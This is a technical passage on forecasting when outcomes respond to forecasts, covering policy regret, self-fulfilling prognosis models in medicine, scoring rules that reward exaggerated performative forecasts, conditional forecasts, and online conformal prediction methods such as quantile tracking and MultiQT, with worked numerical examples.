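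### Regret when outcomes respond

Like stability, regret doesn't account for how other forecasts would have changed the outcomes. It scores the best fixed forecast on the outcomes that occurred, but when outcomes respond to forecasts, using that fixed forecast would have led to different ones.

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) describe the comparison as a peculiar situation in which the opponent reacts to the player's actual moves while the player secretly makes different ones. They instead propose policy regret, which is the player's loss minus the loss the best fixed sequence of moves would have had if the opponent had reacted to that sequence from the start.

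The difference is large in Perdomo's example. These are the totals for a million rounds, leaving out chance fluctuations:

| Forecaster | Squared error | Smooth calibration error | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or 50.1%, by coin toss | 250,000 | 5 | 10 | 240,000 |
| Always 0% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |

By ordinary regret, the forecaster with 25 times the error looks slightly better.

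Arora and colleagues also observe that an algorithm can achieve low regret by increasing the losses of the alternatives it is compared with. An opponent might respond to a certain move by giving every option the maximum loss in the next round. If the algorithm keeps making that move, its losses are as large as possible, but so are those of every alternative, so its regret stays close to zero.

No strategy guarantees low policy regret against every opponent. In a game with two moves, the player must choose one of them in the first round with a probability of at least one half. The opponent can set the loss in every later round to 1 if the player starts with that move, and to 0 otherwise. Ordinary regret is zero because the player's later moves don't affect the loss. But always playing the other move would have led to no loss, so the expected policy regret is at least about half the number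 of rounds.

The guarantee becomes possible if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues divide the game into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and repeat the same move throughout each batch. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent reacts as if the player had always made that move. If the underlying algorithm has regret R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret is at most

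τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For a million rounds, a memory of one round, R(J) = √J and batches of 100, the total is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100, or about 2% per round. A memory of ten rounds raises the middle term to 100,000.

A fixed response function g does not depend on past forecasts, so a forecaster could try each forecast for a while. Publishing 0%, 10%, …, 100% for 1,000 rounds each would show that the two extremes do best, and would add at most about 2,600 in squared error. Such trials are harder to justify when the forecasts concern patients or bank failures.

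*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) states that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts. Calibration keeps its meaning because it involves no comparison with forecasts that nobody issued. It only requires, for example, that the event happened on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, whatever caused it. An insurer whose prices don't affect the event can take such forecasts at face value as long as the pattern continues. But a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen under each option, and the forecast doesn't provide this because it depends on what doctors usually do after seeing it.

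### A prognosis that harms patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, construct a hypothetical case from realistic medical assumptions. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those with a good chance of surviving six months, as predicted from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from exactly the patients it helped.

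Here is the case with invented numbers, for 100 patients of each kind and a cut-off of 50%.

| Tumour | Forecast from old records | Survivors before | Treated afterwards? | Survivors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60 | yes | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 | no | 20 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC, a common measure of performance, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because the patients with the worse forecasts now do even worse.

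The formal model of van Amsterdam and colleagues has one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and one treatment. The hospital previously treated everybody or nobody, and now treats only patients whose forecast exceeds a cut-off. The mix of patients stays the same. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful to a group if that group's outcomes get worse. Under these assumptions:

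- The model is self-fulfilling if treatment never lowers the probability of the predicted event in either group. If treatment lowers it in both groups, the AUC falls.
- The model is harmful exactly when the new policy takes treatment away from a group that it helped or gives it to a group that it hurts.

The model's accuracy on old data appears in neither condition, so a good validation study doesn't rule out harm. A change in AUC can be a good or a bad sign, depending on the policy:

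| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| patients at high risk | nobody | harmful | beneficial |
| patients at high risk | everybody | beneficial | harmful |
| patients with a good prognosis | nobody | beneficial | harmful |
| patients with a good prognosis | everybody | harmful | beneficial |

For example, if doctors begin giving an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people have heart attacks and the AUC falls. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might then withdraw a model that saves lives.

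A calibration check after deployment would at first have revealed the problem with the radiotherapy model, since only 20% of the patients with a 40% forecast now survive. But a beneficial model would fail the same check. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either the treatment policy didn't change or the treatment makes no difference. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment therefore hasn't changed the average outcome in any group.

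Retraining removes the warning. A new model fitted to the latest records forecasts 60% and 20%, the hospital continues to treat only patients with slow-growing tumours, and both forecasts match the observed rates. The retrained model is calibrated and stable, but its forecasts now include the 20 additional deaths. A deliberately false forecast of 55% for fast-growing tumours would save these patients.

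With a cut-off of 30%, two forecasts for fast-growing tumours would be calibrated. If the model forecast 40%, the patients would receive radiotherapy and 40% would survive. If it forecast 20%, they would go untreated and 20% would survive. The average squared error is 0.24 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, so choosing the more accurate forecast would lead to 20 more deaths per 100 patients.

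The theorems cover only a simple setting, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave continuous features and more varied treatment policies to future work. But in simulations within that setting, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

### Paying for honest forecasts

So far the forecaster has had no stake in the event beyond forecasting it, but a forecaster who is paid for accuracy has a reason to make the event more predictable. The payment usually follows a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster whose forecasts don't affect events earns the most, on average, by reporting their true belief. If the rule is strictly proper, as squared error is when counted as a penalty, any other report earns less on average.

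*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) analyses a simple case in which the probability of an event moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose an economist believes inflation has an 80% chance of exceeding 3%, and that publishing a forecast will move this probability a quarter of the way towards the forecast. A forecast of 80% is self-consistent and has an expected squared error of 0.16. If the economist publishes 95% instead, the probability rises to only 83.75%, so the forecast is more than 11 percentage points too high, but its expected squared error falls to 0.149, the lowest available.

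Small exaggerations always pay in this model unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. Publishing 80% + δ makes the expected squared error

0.16 − 0.15δ + 0.5δ².

The benefit of a more predictable event is proportional to δ, while the loss from misreporting is proportional to δ², which is much smaller when δ is small. Chan proves that the same is true of every strictly proper scoring rule, even if the user audits forecasters and fines them for misreporting. An expected fine of 2δ² would lower the economist's best forecast from 95% to 83%, but no fine proportional to δ² would lower it all the way to 80%.

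Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee regardless of accuracy and relying on the audit alone, so that the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. However, to measure how far a forecast is from the true probability, an auditor must already know a good deal about that probability. Chan also doubts that the audit's fines make sense for algorithms.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the problem is general. They call a forecast honest, or self-consistent, if it equals the forecaster's belief after making it. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any forecast without probabilities of 0 or 1, outcomes can respond to forecasts in a way that makes that forecast the only self-consistent one but gives another a higher score. If the way outcomes respond is drawn at random from a sufficiently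 smooth distribution, a best-scoring forecast whose probabilities are all strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being self-consistent.

The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring forecast p differs from the resulting probability by at most L|p − ½|, where L is the steepest slope of the response. The economist's error equals this limit, 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. The average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

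For yes-or-no events, a special scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if the user knows a limit on L. But with L = 1 and an error tolerance of 0.01, the rule penalizes a small mistake near a probability of two thirds about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. Every rule that achieves such a tolerance has penalties that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a level that, for small L, is proportional to L.

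Honesty also doesn't determine which self-consistent forecast to choose. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money based on the forecast. If the AI forecasts 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run becomes the number it forecast. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so an AI scored this way has no reason to prefer 10%, even though it makes a run much less likely.

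They suggest training forecasters to fit the outcomes that past forecasts brought about, without rewarding them for changing those outcomes. Retraining and some forms of no-regret learning do this, and under suitable conditions they lead to self-consistent forecasts. Ignoring how forecasts steer outcomes made retraining very inaccurate in Perdomo's example, but here it removes the incentive to manipulate. The process may reach different self-consistent forecasts depending on where it starts.

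### A separate forecast for each action

A forecaster can often avoid the feedback by stating what will happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a Covid-19 example. Suppose a government imposes social distancing exactly when the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and many infections occur exactly when it doesn't impose distancing. No single probability is then correct. But a forecaster can correctly give a 100% chance of many infections without distancing and a 0% chance with it, whatever the government decides.

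Forecasting an outcome conditional on an action works if the forecast affects the outcome only through that action. The probability of the outcome given the action is then the same for every forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that a forecaster who knows only which variables influence which can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if this requirement holds. The requirement fails if the forecast frightens readers into staying at home before the government acts. The forecaster could add the readers' behaviour to the condition, but would then need a forecast for every combination of policy and behaviour.

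Conditional forecasts would also have helped in the radiotherapy case. For fast-growing tumours, the hospital would have seen a 40% chance of survival with treatment and 20% without it. For slow-growing tumours, it would have seen 60% either way. The hospital would then have had reason to spare patients with slow-growing tumours the side effects of treatment.

Even correct conditional forecasts may not earn the best score. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, a project succeeds with probability 50% under plan A and 25% under plan B, and a manager picks the plan with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster announces 20% for plan A, the manager picks plan B and the expected error falls to 0.1875. Nobody discovers the lie, because plan A never goes ahead. The forecasts for plan B are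 perfectly calibrated, but the manager's projects succeed half as often as they would under plan A.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent such manipulation if the forecaster's influence on the choice of action can take any form. They consider three other payments, which would give these expected values in the example:

| Payment | Honest forecasts | 20% announced for plan A |
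|---|---|---|
| 1 − squared error | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Success (1 or 0) + 0.2 × (1 − squared error) | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Minus the estimated squared calibration gap | 0 | 0 |
| (1 − squared error) ÷ probability of the chosen plan | 1.56 | 1.47 |

Paying the forecaster partly for success aligns the forecaster's interests with the manager's. The accuracy bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected success between any two plans, here 0.25, so that the forecaster never gains by steering the manager to a worse plan. This requires the user to know a lower limit on that difference and the manager to always follow the forecasts.

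The calibration gap is the difference between the forecast and p, the event's frequency under the chosen plan. Subtracting p(1 − p), the part due to the event's own unpredictability, from the expected squared error leaves the expected squared gap. A forecaster paid according to the squared gap alone gains nothing from steering the manager towards predictable plans. Estimating the squared gap without bias requires at least two outcomes for each plan the manager uses. But the payment is the same for the honest and the false forecast of plan A, so the forecaster has no incentive to choose either one.

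To test both forecasts, the manager has to choose each plan some of the time. Dividing each score by the probability of choosing that plan then gives both plans equal weight on average, so a forecaster scores best by reporting honestly. If the manager picks the less promising plan for 10% of projects, its scores are multiplied by ten. The drawback is that those projects use the less promising plan.

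Choosing actions at random also makes retraining safe. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of retraining yields the correct conditional forecasts if every action has a positive probability after every forecast and the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. The proof assumes unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Further retraining doesn't change these forecasts. They are optimal when the loss is the calibration gap, but not necessarily when it is squared error.

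Hospitals rarely meet these conditions. Once the hospital in the example stops treating fast-growing tumours, it collects no more data on how those patients do with radiotherapy. If doctors choose treatments partly based on signs of frailty that the model doesn't include, survival among treated patients doesn't show what the treatment would do for the others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to a randomly chosen group of caregivers. Comparing their patients' average outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients would show whether using the model helps, however accurate its forecasts are.

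## Drifting distributions and guarantees on the long-run average

A forecast can go out of date even if nobody reacts to it. Demand for electricity changes with the seasons, the economy and the spread of heat pumps, so a model that fitted last year's data may give forecasts that are too low for most of this year. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects for such drift without modelling it. The forecaster makes the prediction sets larger after an outcome falls outside them and smaller after one falls inside. For every sequence of outcomes, this guarantees that the share falling inside the sets approaches the target rate in the long run.

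### Wider after a miss, narrower after a hit

The quantile tracker, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) describe in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, is the simplest form of the method. Suppose a grid operator has a daily forecast of peak demand and wants an upper limit that demand will stay at or below on 90% of days. The limit is this base forecast plus an offset θ, which the operator updates every evening:

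θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η(m_t − 0.1).

Here m_t is 1 if demand exceeded the limit and 0 if it didn't, and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 gigawatts (GW), a miss raises the offset by 0.09 GW and a hit lowers it by 0.01 GW, so nine hits cancel one miss. These are six invented days:

| Day | Offset (GW) | Demand minus base forecast (GW) | Result | New offset (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | miss | 0.09 |
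| 2 | 0.09 | 0.05 | hit | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.30 | miss | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.17 | −0.10 | hit | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.12 | hit | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.25 | miss | 0.24 |

A miss rate of 10% would give 0.6 misses in six days, so three misses are 2.4 too many, and the final offset is exactly 0.1 × 2.4. If we add up the updates over T days, all the offsets in between cancel, which leaves

θ_{T+1} − θ_1 = η × (number of misses − 0.1T).

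The offset is therefore a running count of excess misses, multiplied by η. It can't become very large if the base forecast is never wrong by more than some amount R. Once the offset reaches R, a hit is certain and the offset falls. Once it drops below −R, a miss is certain and it rises. An offset that starts at zero therefore never goes beyond R + η in either direction. Dividing by ηT, and allowing for a bad starting offset, gives

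|miss rate − 0.1| ≤ (2|θ_1| + R + η)/(ηT).

With θ_1 = 0, R = 1 GW, η = 0.1 GW and T = 1,000 days, the right-hand side is 1.1/100, or 1.1 percentage points.

The argument doesn't rely on a probability distribution, so demand may drift, jump or follow any other pattern. It may even be chosen in response to the limit. Ordinary calibration fails in that case because it keeps a separate total for each forecast value. Coverage can still be guaranteed because it has only one total, so misses at low limits can offset hits at high ones.

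The original method of Gibbs and Candès adjusts the level of a quantile instead of the limit itself. The limit is that quantile of recent errors, as in split conformal inference. With their step size of 0.005, a miss raises the level from 90% to 90.45% and a hit lowers it to 89.95%. If the level rises above 100%, the prediction set contains every possible outcome, and if it falls below 0%, the set is empty. The level therefore can't go more than one step outside this range, so the guarantee holds however large the errors are. But for a 90% target, the bound on the gap between actual and target coverage is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 days.

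Larger steps improve that bound but produce infinite sets more often. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani compared the two methods on the daily opening price of Amazon shares from 2006 to 2014. With large steps, both kept coverage very close to 90%, but adaptive conformal inference did so by often returning infinite sets.

### If the errors keep growing

The operator can run the tracker without knowing R, but the guarantee holds only if the errors have some limit. Suppose the base forecast is too low by 0.1 GW on the first day, 0.2 GW on the second, and so on. The offset can rise by only 0.09 GW a day, so it never catches up and coverage stays at 0%.

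Errors that grow more slowly do less harm. In *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) prove that R can be replaced by the largest possible error up to day T, as long as that error grows more slowly than T. If errors can reach √T GW by day T, the bound is about 32 percentage points after 1,000 days and 1 percentage point after a million.

A different update removes the condition. In "error integration", the operator makes the limit infinite whenever the count of excess misses reaches a threshold, which forces a hit. The threshold may grow, but more slowly than T. With a threshold of √T, the excess can't exceed √T + 1, so the miss rate is within 3.3 percentage points of its target after 1,000 days, whatever the errors are. But in the example with steadily growing errors, where the tracker always missed, the operator might have to announce an infinite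 limit on about nine days out of ten.

### Coverage without low regret

The quantile tracker is an instance of gradient descent, the standard method of reducing a loss by taking small steps downhill. For a 90% limit, the loss it uses, called the quantile loss, is 0.9 times the gap in gigawatts when demand is above the limit and 0.1 times the gap when demand is below. The slope of the loss with respect to the limit is therefore −0.9 after a miss and 0.1 after a hit, and the tracker updates the limit by subtracting η times this slope.

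Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani define gradient equilibrium as the condition that these slopes average out to zero over time. For quantile loss, this means correct long-run coverage. For squared error, the slope is the forecast minus the outcome, so equilibrium means the forecasts are right on average. Adding a tracked offset to any model's predictions can remove their long-run bias, and using a separate offset for each of several non-overlapping groups can remove the bias in every group. They applied this to predicted lengths of hospital stay, grouping patients by ethnicity and by marital status.

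Most work on online learning aims instead at low regret, which ensures neither unbiased forecasts nor correct coverage. If daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, a forecaster who is exactly 5 degrees too high every day has the same average squared error as the best constant forecast, and so has zero regret despite a bias of 5 degrees. If demand is 10 GW every day, an operator whose limits approach 10 GW from above has almost no regret in the long run, but covers demand on 100% of days instead of 90%.

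Gradient equilibrium also does not ensure low regret. Steps of constant size keep the forecasts moving even when the best forecast is fixed, and this movement adds to the loss. The usual remedy in online learning is to shrink the steps over time, but this makes the forecaster slower to respond to later drift.

### What the average hides

A 90% limit that covers demand on every summer day and on 80% of winter days has the right coverage over the year, but the operator may still run short of power on one winter day in five, when shortages matter most. A limit that covers 90% of days in each season would have the same overall coverage.

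With very large steps, the quantile tracker behaves much like Perdomo and Recht's trick of announcing everything nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time. With η = 100 GW, a single miss raises the offset by 90 GW, and it then falls by 10 GW a day until another miss becomes possible. The operator's limits are on average about 45 GW too high. But the bound on the coverage error after 1,000 days is now 0.1 percentage points, eleven times tighter than before. Choosing η to make the guarantee as tight as possible would therefore produce useless sets.

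How much protection does the tracker give over a shorter period? The same cancellation works for any window of w days. The offsets at the start and end of the window both lie between −(R + η) and R + η, so they differ by at most 2(R + η), and the miss rate within the window is off by at most

2(R + η)/(ηw).

With R = 1 GW and η = 0.1 GW, the bound is 22/w for a window of w days. That is 0.22 percentage points over 10,000 days, 2.2 over 1,000 days and 22 over 100 days, so coverage in a 100-day window can be anywhere from 68% to 100%.

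The lower end is plausible. Suppose demand has been 1 GW below the base forecast for a long time, so the offset has settled near −1 GW. Then a heatwave begins, and demand is 1 GW above the base forecast every day. It takes 23 consecutive misses to raise the offset above 1 GW, after which the tracker misses about one day in ten. Over the first 100 days of the heatwave, the tracker misses 30 times, so coverage is 70%.

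A symmetric interval around the base forecast does better, because the relevant error is then a distance between 0 and R, so the offset has to move only about half as far. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, show that the miss rate in every window exceeds its target by at most (R + η)/(ηw), or 11/w with the numbers above. They use the tracked quantity as a warning that conditions have changed. In their highway simulation, a car switches to a cautious policy when its predictions become unreliable. They trained the policies at 20 to 30 metres per second and then allowed speeds of up to 40. Runs could last up to 40 seconds, and the car that could switch lasted 37.8 seconds on average, compared with 19.4 for the fast policy alone. But it averaged 23.9 metres per second, compared with 35.1 for the fast policy.

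Actual coverage over short windows can be much steadier than the bound suggests. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of share prices and measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. At their step size, the worst-case bound lets coverage in such a window differ from the 90% target by about 40 percentage points. The observed coverage stayed within the range expected if each interval had an independent 10% chance of missing, which gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Without the adaptive correction, coverage strayed far from 90%, for instance on Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis. The uncorrected method clearly failed on the four stocks they plot, which were chosen for that reason, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve they examined.

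### Choosing the step size

In the heatwave example, the step size determines both how long the misses continue and how far the limit moves after an ordinary miss, when nothing has changed.

| Step size η (GW) | Consecutive misses when the heatwave begins | Rise after one miss (GW) | Bound for a 100-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 223 | 0.009 | none |
| 0.1 | 23 | 0.09 | 22 points |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 4 points |

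*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) describes the same trade-off for more elaborate trackers. Aggressive settings restore coverage quickly but can make both coverage and width oscillate, while slow settings can leave coverage too low for a long time after a change. In a model of gradual drift, Gibbs and Candès find that the best step size is proportional to the square root of how much the ideal level changes per round. Forecasters don't know the speed of drift in advance, so Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani use a rule of thumb, setting the step to a tenth of the largest recent error.

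Shrinking steps suit stable data better because the limit can settle, whereas constant steps keep next-round coverage fluctuating. But shrinking steps have a weaker guarantee. Gui and colleagues give the bound for steps proportional to a power of t. For a symmetric interval with R = 1 and steps of 0.1/√t, the bound is 11/√T, which is 35 percentage points after 1,000 rounds, compared with 1.1 for constant steps.

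A tracker that only reacts has to miss before it can adjust. If the errors follow a pattern, a second model can forecast them and adjust the prediction set in advance. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani call this "scorecasting". It keeps the long-run guarantee when combined with error integration, however bad the second model is. They tested the combination on four-week-ahead forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in California, with a coverage target of 80%. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the official ensemble's intervals missed eight times and the adjusted intervals three times. The second model could learn from other states, where the wave arrived at about the same time. When the errors have no pattern left to predict, scorecasting only adds noise, and it made the results worse in some of their experiments on Amazon shares.

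Old misses can also distort the correction. On Google shares, adding error integration steadied the coverage of a slow tracker for most of the record, but it began to oscillate towards the end. The researchers attribute this partly to counting misses over all time, because after several years the total can look fine even when recent coverage is poor. They suggest counting only the misses in a recent window.

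### Aiming at every interval

A forecaster can run several trackers with different step sizes and give more weight to those with the lowest recent losses. Weight shifts toward larger step sizes after a sudden change and back toward smaller ones in stable periods. These methods aim to perform well over every interval of time, not only over the whole record.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) reviews the coverage guarantees of online conformal methods. A later method by Gibbs and Candès guarantees coverage over all time intervals of a chosen length if the distribution of errors is smooth enough, but its long-run coverage is slightly biased. In 2023, Bhatnagar and colleagues extended the guarantee to time intervals of every length at once, using an online learning method that keeps regret low on each interval.

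Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani point out that, without assumptions, guaranteeing coverage at each time would require infinitely wide intervals.

### Time windows as tests for probability forecasts

A calibration guarantee for probabilities also applies only to an average over the whole record, so it allows long runs of bad forecasts. Forecaster can limit these runs by adding tests for particular periods, because the features x_t can include the date. The critic may then demand calibration within a month or a year, just as it may for the days with a west wind. If the periods don't overlap, Forecaster can instead start a fresh copy of the method at the beginning of each one. With the kernel methods, adding these periods as tests is equivalent to restarting, because rounds in different periods then have a similarity of zero and earlier periods no longer influence the forecast.

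These are the resulting limits on the error per round in each window, using the bounds for Hart's and Vovk's methods:

| Window length | Ordinary calibration (simultaneous protocol) | Smooth calibration (either protocol) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.5% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 0.8% |

A stretch of 100 days that straddles a restart has a weaker limit. Its sum combines the end of one window with the beginning of the next, so it can reach three times the limit for a single window, or about 25% per round.

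Testing several window lengths at once loosens the bound. Suppose the critic checks windows of 10, 100 and 1,000 days, each nested in the next longer one, and Forecaster handles them by adding up three kernels. Each day then counts in three windows, so over each 1,000 days the bound is 0.82 × √3,000, or about 45, for every window. That is 4.5% per day for the longest window and 45% for a 100-day window. For a 10-day window the bound is larger than the number of days, so it guarantees nothing.

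Forecaster can also avoid fixed windows by forgetting old rounds continuously, as Foster and Hart's smoothly calibrated method does with its fixed memory. Over a large enough number of the most recent rounds, the online regression behind it is guaranteed to have an average squared error only slightly larger than that of the best fixed linear rule for those rounds. Foster and Hart mention occasional restarts as a "seemingly less elegant" alternative. With either approach, a shorter memory lets Forecaster adjust to drift faster but leaves less data for averaging out chance.

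### Many quantiles in the right order

People who use the same forecast often need different limits. A hospital planning for an epidemic may want a level that deaths will exceed only 1% of the time, while a newspaper may report the median. Running a separate tracker for each level usually produces contradictions, such as a median above the 60% quantile. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, found such contradictions in 87% of weeks on average when they ran separate trackers on forecasts of Covid-19 deaths.

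Sorting the quantiles before publishing them puts them in order but can destroy calibration, because each tracker's guarantee applies only to its own limits. If sorting keeps replacing the median tracker's limit with another tracker's, the published median no longer has a guarantee. Ding and colleagues construct sequences on which its coverage stays wrong forever.

Their method, MultiQT, keeps a hidden limit for each level and publishes these limits after replacing any that are out of order with their average. It then updates each hidden limit according to whether the published limit was a hit or a miss. Suppose the hidden limit is 10.4 GW for the 50% level and 10.2 GW for the 60% level, with η = 0.1 GW and the same base forecast for both levels. These limits are out of order, so MultiQT publishes 10.3 GW for both.

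| Demand | New hidden 50% limit | New hidden 60% limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 10.3 GW (both hit) | 10.35 | 10.16 | 0.19 |
| above 10.3 GW (both miss) | 10.45 | 10.26 | 0.19 |

The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.19 GW whatever the demand, so the hidden limits move back towards the right order. Ding and colleagues call the general property "inward flow". It lets them bound the hidden offsets, and the cancellation argument then gives long-run coverage at every level. If the published quantiles must be some minimum distance apart, instead of merely in order, the property fails and calibration can fail too.

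The guarantee is much weaker than for a single quantile. For m levels, the closest of which is a distance d from 0 or 1, the coverage error at each level is at most

√(m/T + 2Rm²/(ηdT))

if the hidden offsets start at zero. Take 23 levels from 1% to 99%, with R = 1 and η = 0.1 as before. The bound then falls to 1 percentage point only after about 10 billion rounds. When every level starts from the same point forecast, a sharper bound applies, but that still requires about 12 million. The case for MultiQT on records of ordinary length therefore rests on experiments.

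Ding and colleagues ran MultiQT on archived forecasts of weekly Covid-19 deaths by 15 teams for all 50 US states, made one to four weeks ahead with 23 quantile levels. The records cover between 68 and 152 weeks. Averaged over the states, calibration improved for every team at every horizon, and for most teams the remaining error was close to zero. They also ran it on day-ahead forecasts for 264 wind and 226 solar sites in Texas during 2018, with 99 quantile levels. The original wind forecasts were generally too high and the solar forecasts too narrow, and MultiQT largely corrected both. Where outcomes arrived too late for the next forecast, they used a version with delayed updates. These results describe coverage over each whole record and don't show how good it was in any particular month.

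Average quantile loss, which also penalizes unnecessary width, stayed about the same or fell slightly for the Covid-19 forecasts and often fell sharply for solar power, so the better calibration doesn't seem to have come from making the forecasts vaguer. In theory, calibration and low quantile loss conflict somewhat, because larger steps improve the calibration bound and smaller ones improve the regret bound. Steps proportional to T^(−1/3) make both errors shrink at the rate T^(−1/3). Ding and colleagues don't know whether a better method could avoid the compromise.

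### How small the sets can be

Two methods with the same coverage can differ greatly in the size of their prediction sets. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Based Feature Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, measure errors in a neural network's internal representation and give more weight to past days that resemble the current one. Their intervals were up to 88% narrower than those of standard adaptive conformal inference, at the same target coverage. Both methods have essentially the same coverage guarantee, so comparing the guarantees would not reveal this difference.

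Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, studies how narrow a forecaster can guarantee its prediction intervals will be. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the forecaster's intervals are compared with the narrowest fixed interval that would have reached the target coverage in hindsight. For exchangeable data, a forecaster can match that width while the rate of misses beyond what the target allows goes to zero.

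Arbitrary sequences are harder. A forecaster who wants to stay within a factor μ of the best width may have to accept more misses than the target rate α allows, by a factor of about

log(1/s)/log μ,

where s is the smallest width that matters. With s = 0.001 and μ = 5, this factor is 4.3, so a target of 1% misses can become about 4%, ignoring constants. Allowing intervals up to 32 times too wide would bring it down to 2%.

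To see why, suppose the outcomes stay close to 0.5 at first and then αT of them land much farther away. If the rest return to the centre, the best interval in hindsight is a narrow one that leaves out all the distant outcomes. A forecaster who has promised to stay close to its width must have missed most of them. But if the next αT outcomes land even farther away, the best interval includes the earlier group and leaves out only the new one, and the forecaster has now missed most of both groups. This can happen again at every scale from s up to 1.

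Srinivas's algorithm achieves this trade-off up to constant factors. It keeps the same interval until the misses exceed their allowance, then takes the narrowest interval that would have been good enough so far and widens it by the factor μ. The quantile tracker instead keeps the number of misses on target for every bounded sequence, but as a result it can't guarantee widths within any small factor of the best.

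A forecaster who doesn't know whether the data are stable can't have the best guarantee for both cases. Srinivas proves that any algorithm with a width guarantee on arbitrary sequences must make too many misses, by a factor of order min(log(1/s)/log μ, log(1/α)), on some sequence of independent draws from a single distribution. For regret, however, algorithms that protect against arbitrary sequences can achieve the same rate as algorithms for independent draws.

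## What must be assumed to guarantee the next forecast

A grid operator who schedules power stations for tomorrow needs tomorrow's limit to hold, and a good average over past days doesn't guarantee that. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) proves that no method can guarantee it without some assumption about where tomorrow's outcome comes from. The result applies when outcomes can be any number and the forecaster always announces a bounded prediction set. For any source of data and any small ε, there is a second source that behaves identically up to and including tomorrow's features but then, with probability at least 1 − ε, gives tomorrow's outcome at least a 1 − ε chance of falling outside the set.

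In the second source, tomorrow's outcome lies beyond M, a number chosen so large that tomorrow's set lies between −M and M with probability at least 1 − ε. The forecaster has seen nothing unusual and so announces the same set as before. Only the set of all possible outcomes is guaranteed to contain tomorrow's outcome under every such source. If an operator already knows that demand can reach 40 GW but no more, for example, the lowest upper limit guaranteed to hold is still 40 GW.

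A useful guarantee therefore needs an assumption that connects tomorrow with the past. The strongest one in common use is exchangeability.

### Exchangeable data

Split conformal prediction assumes only exchangeability. For a target coverage of 1 − α, it takes the model's absolute errors on n past days that were not used to fit the model and finds the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The interval extends by that amount on either side of the model's prediction.

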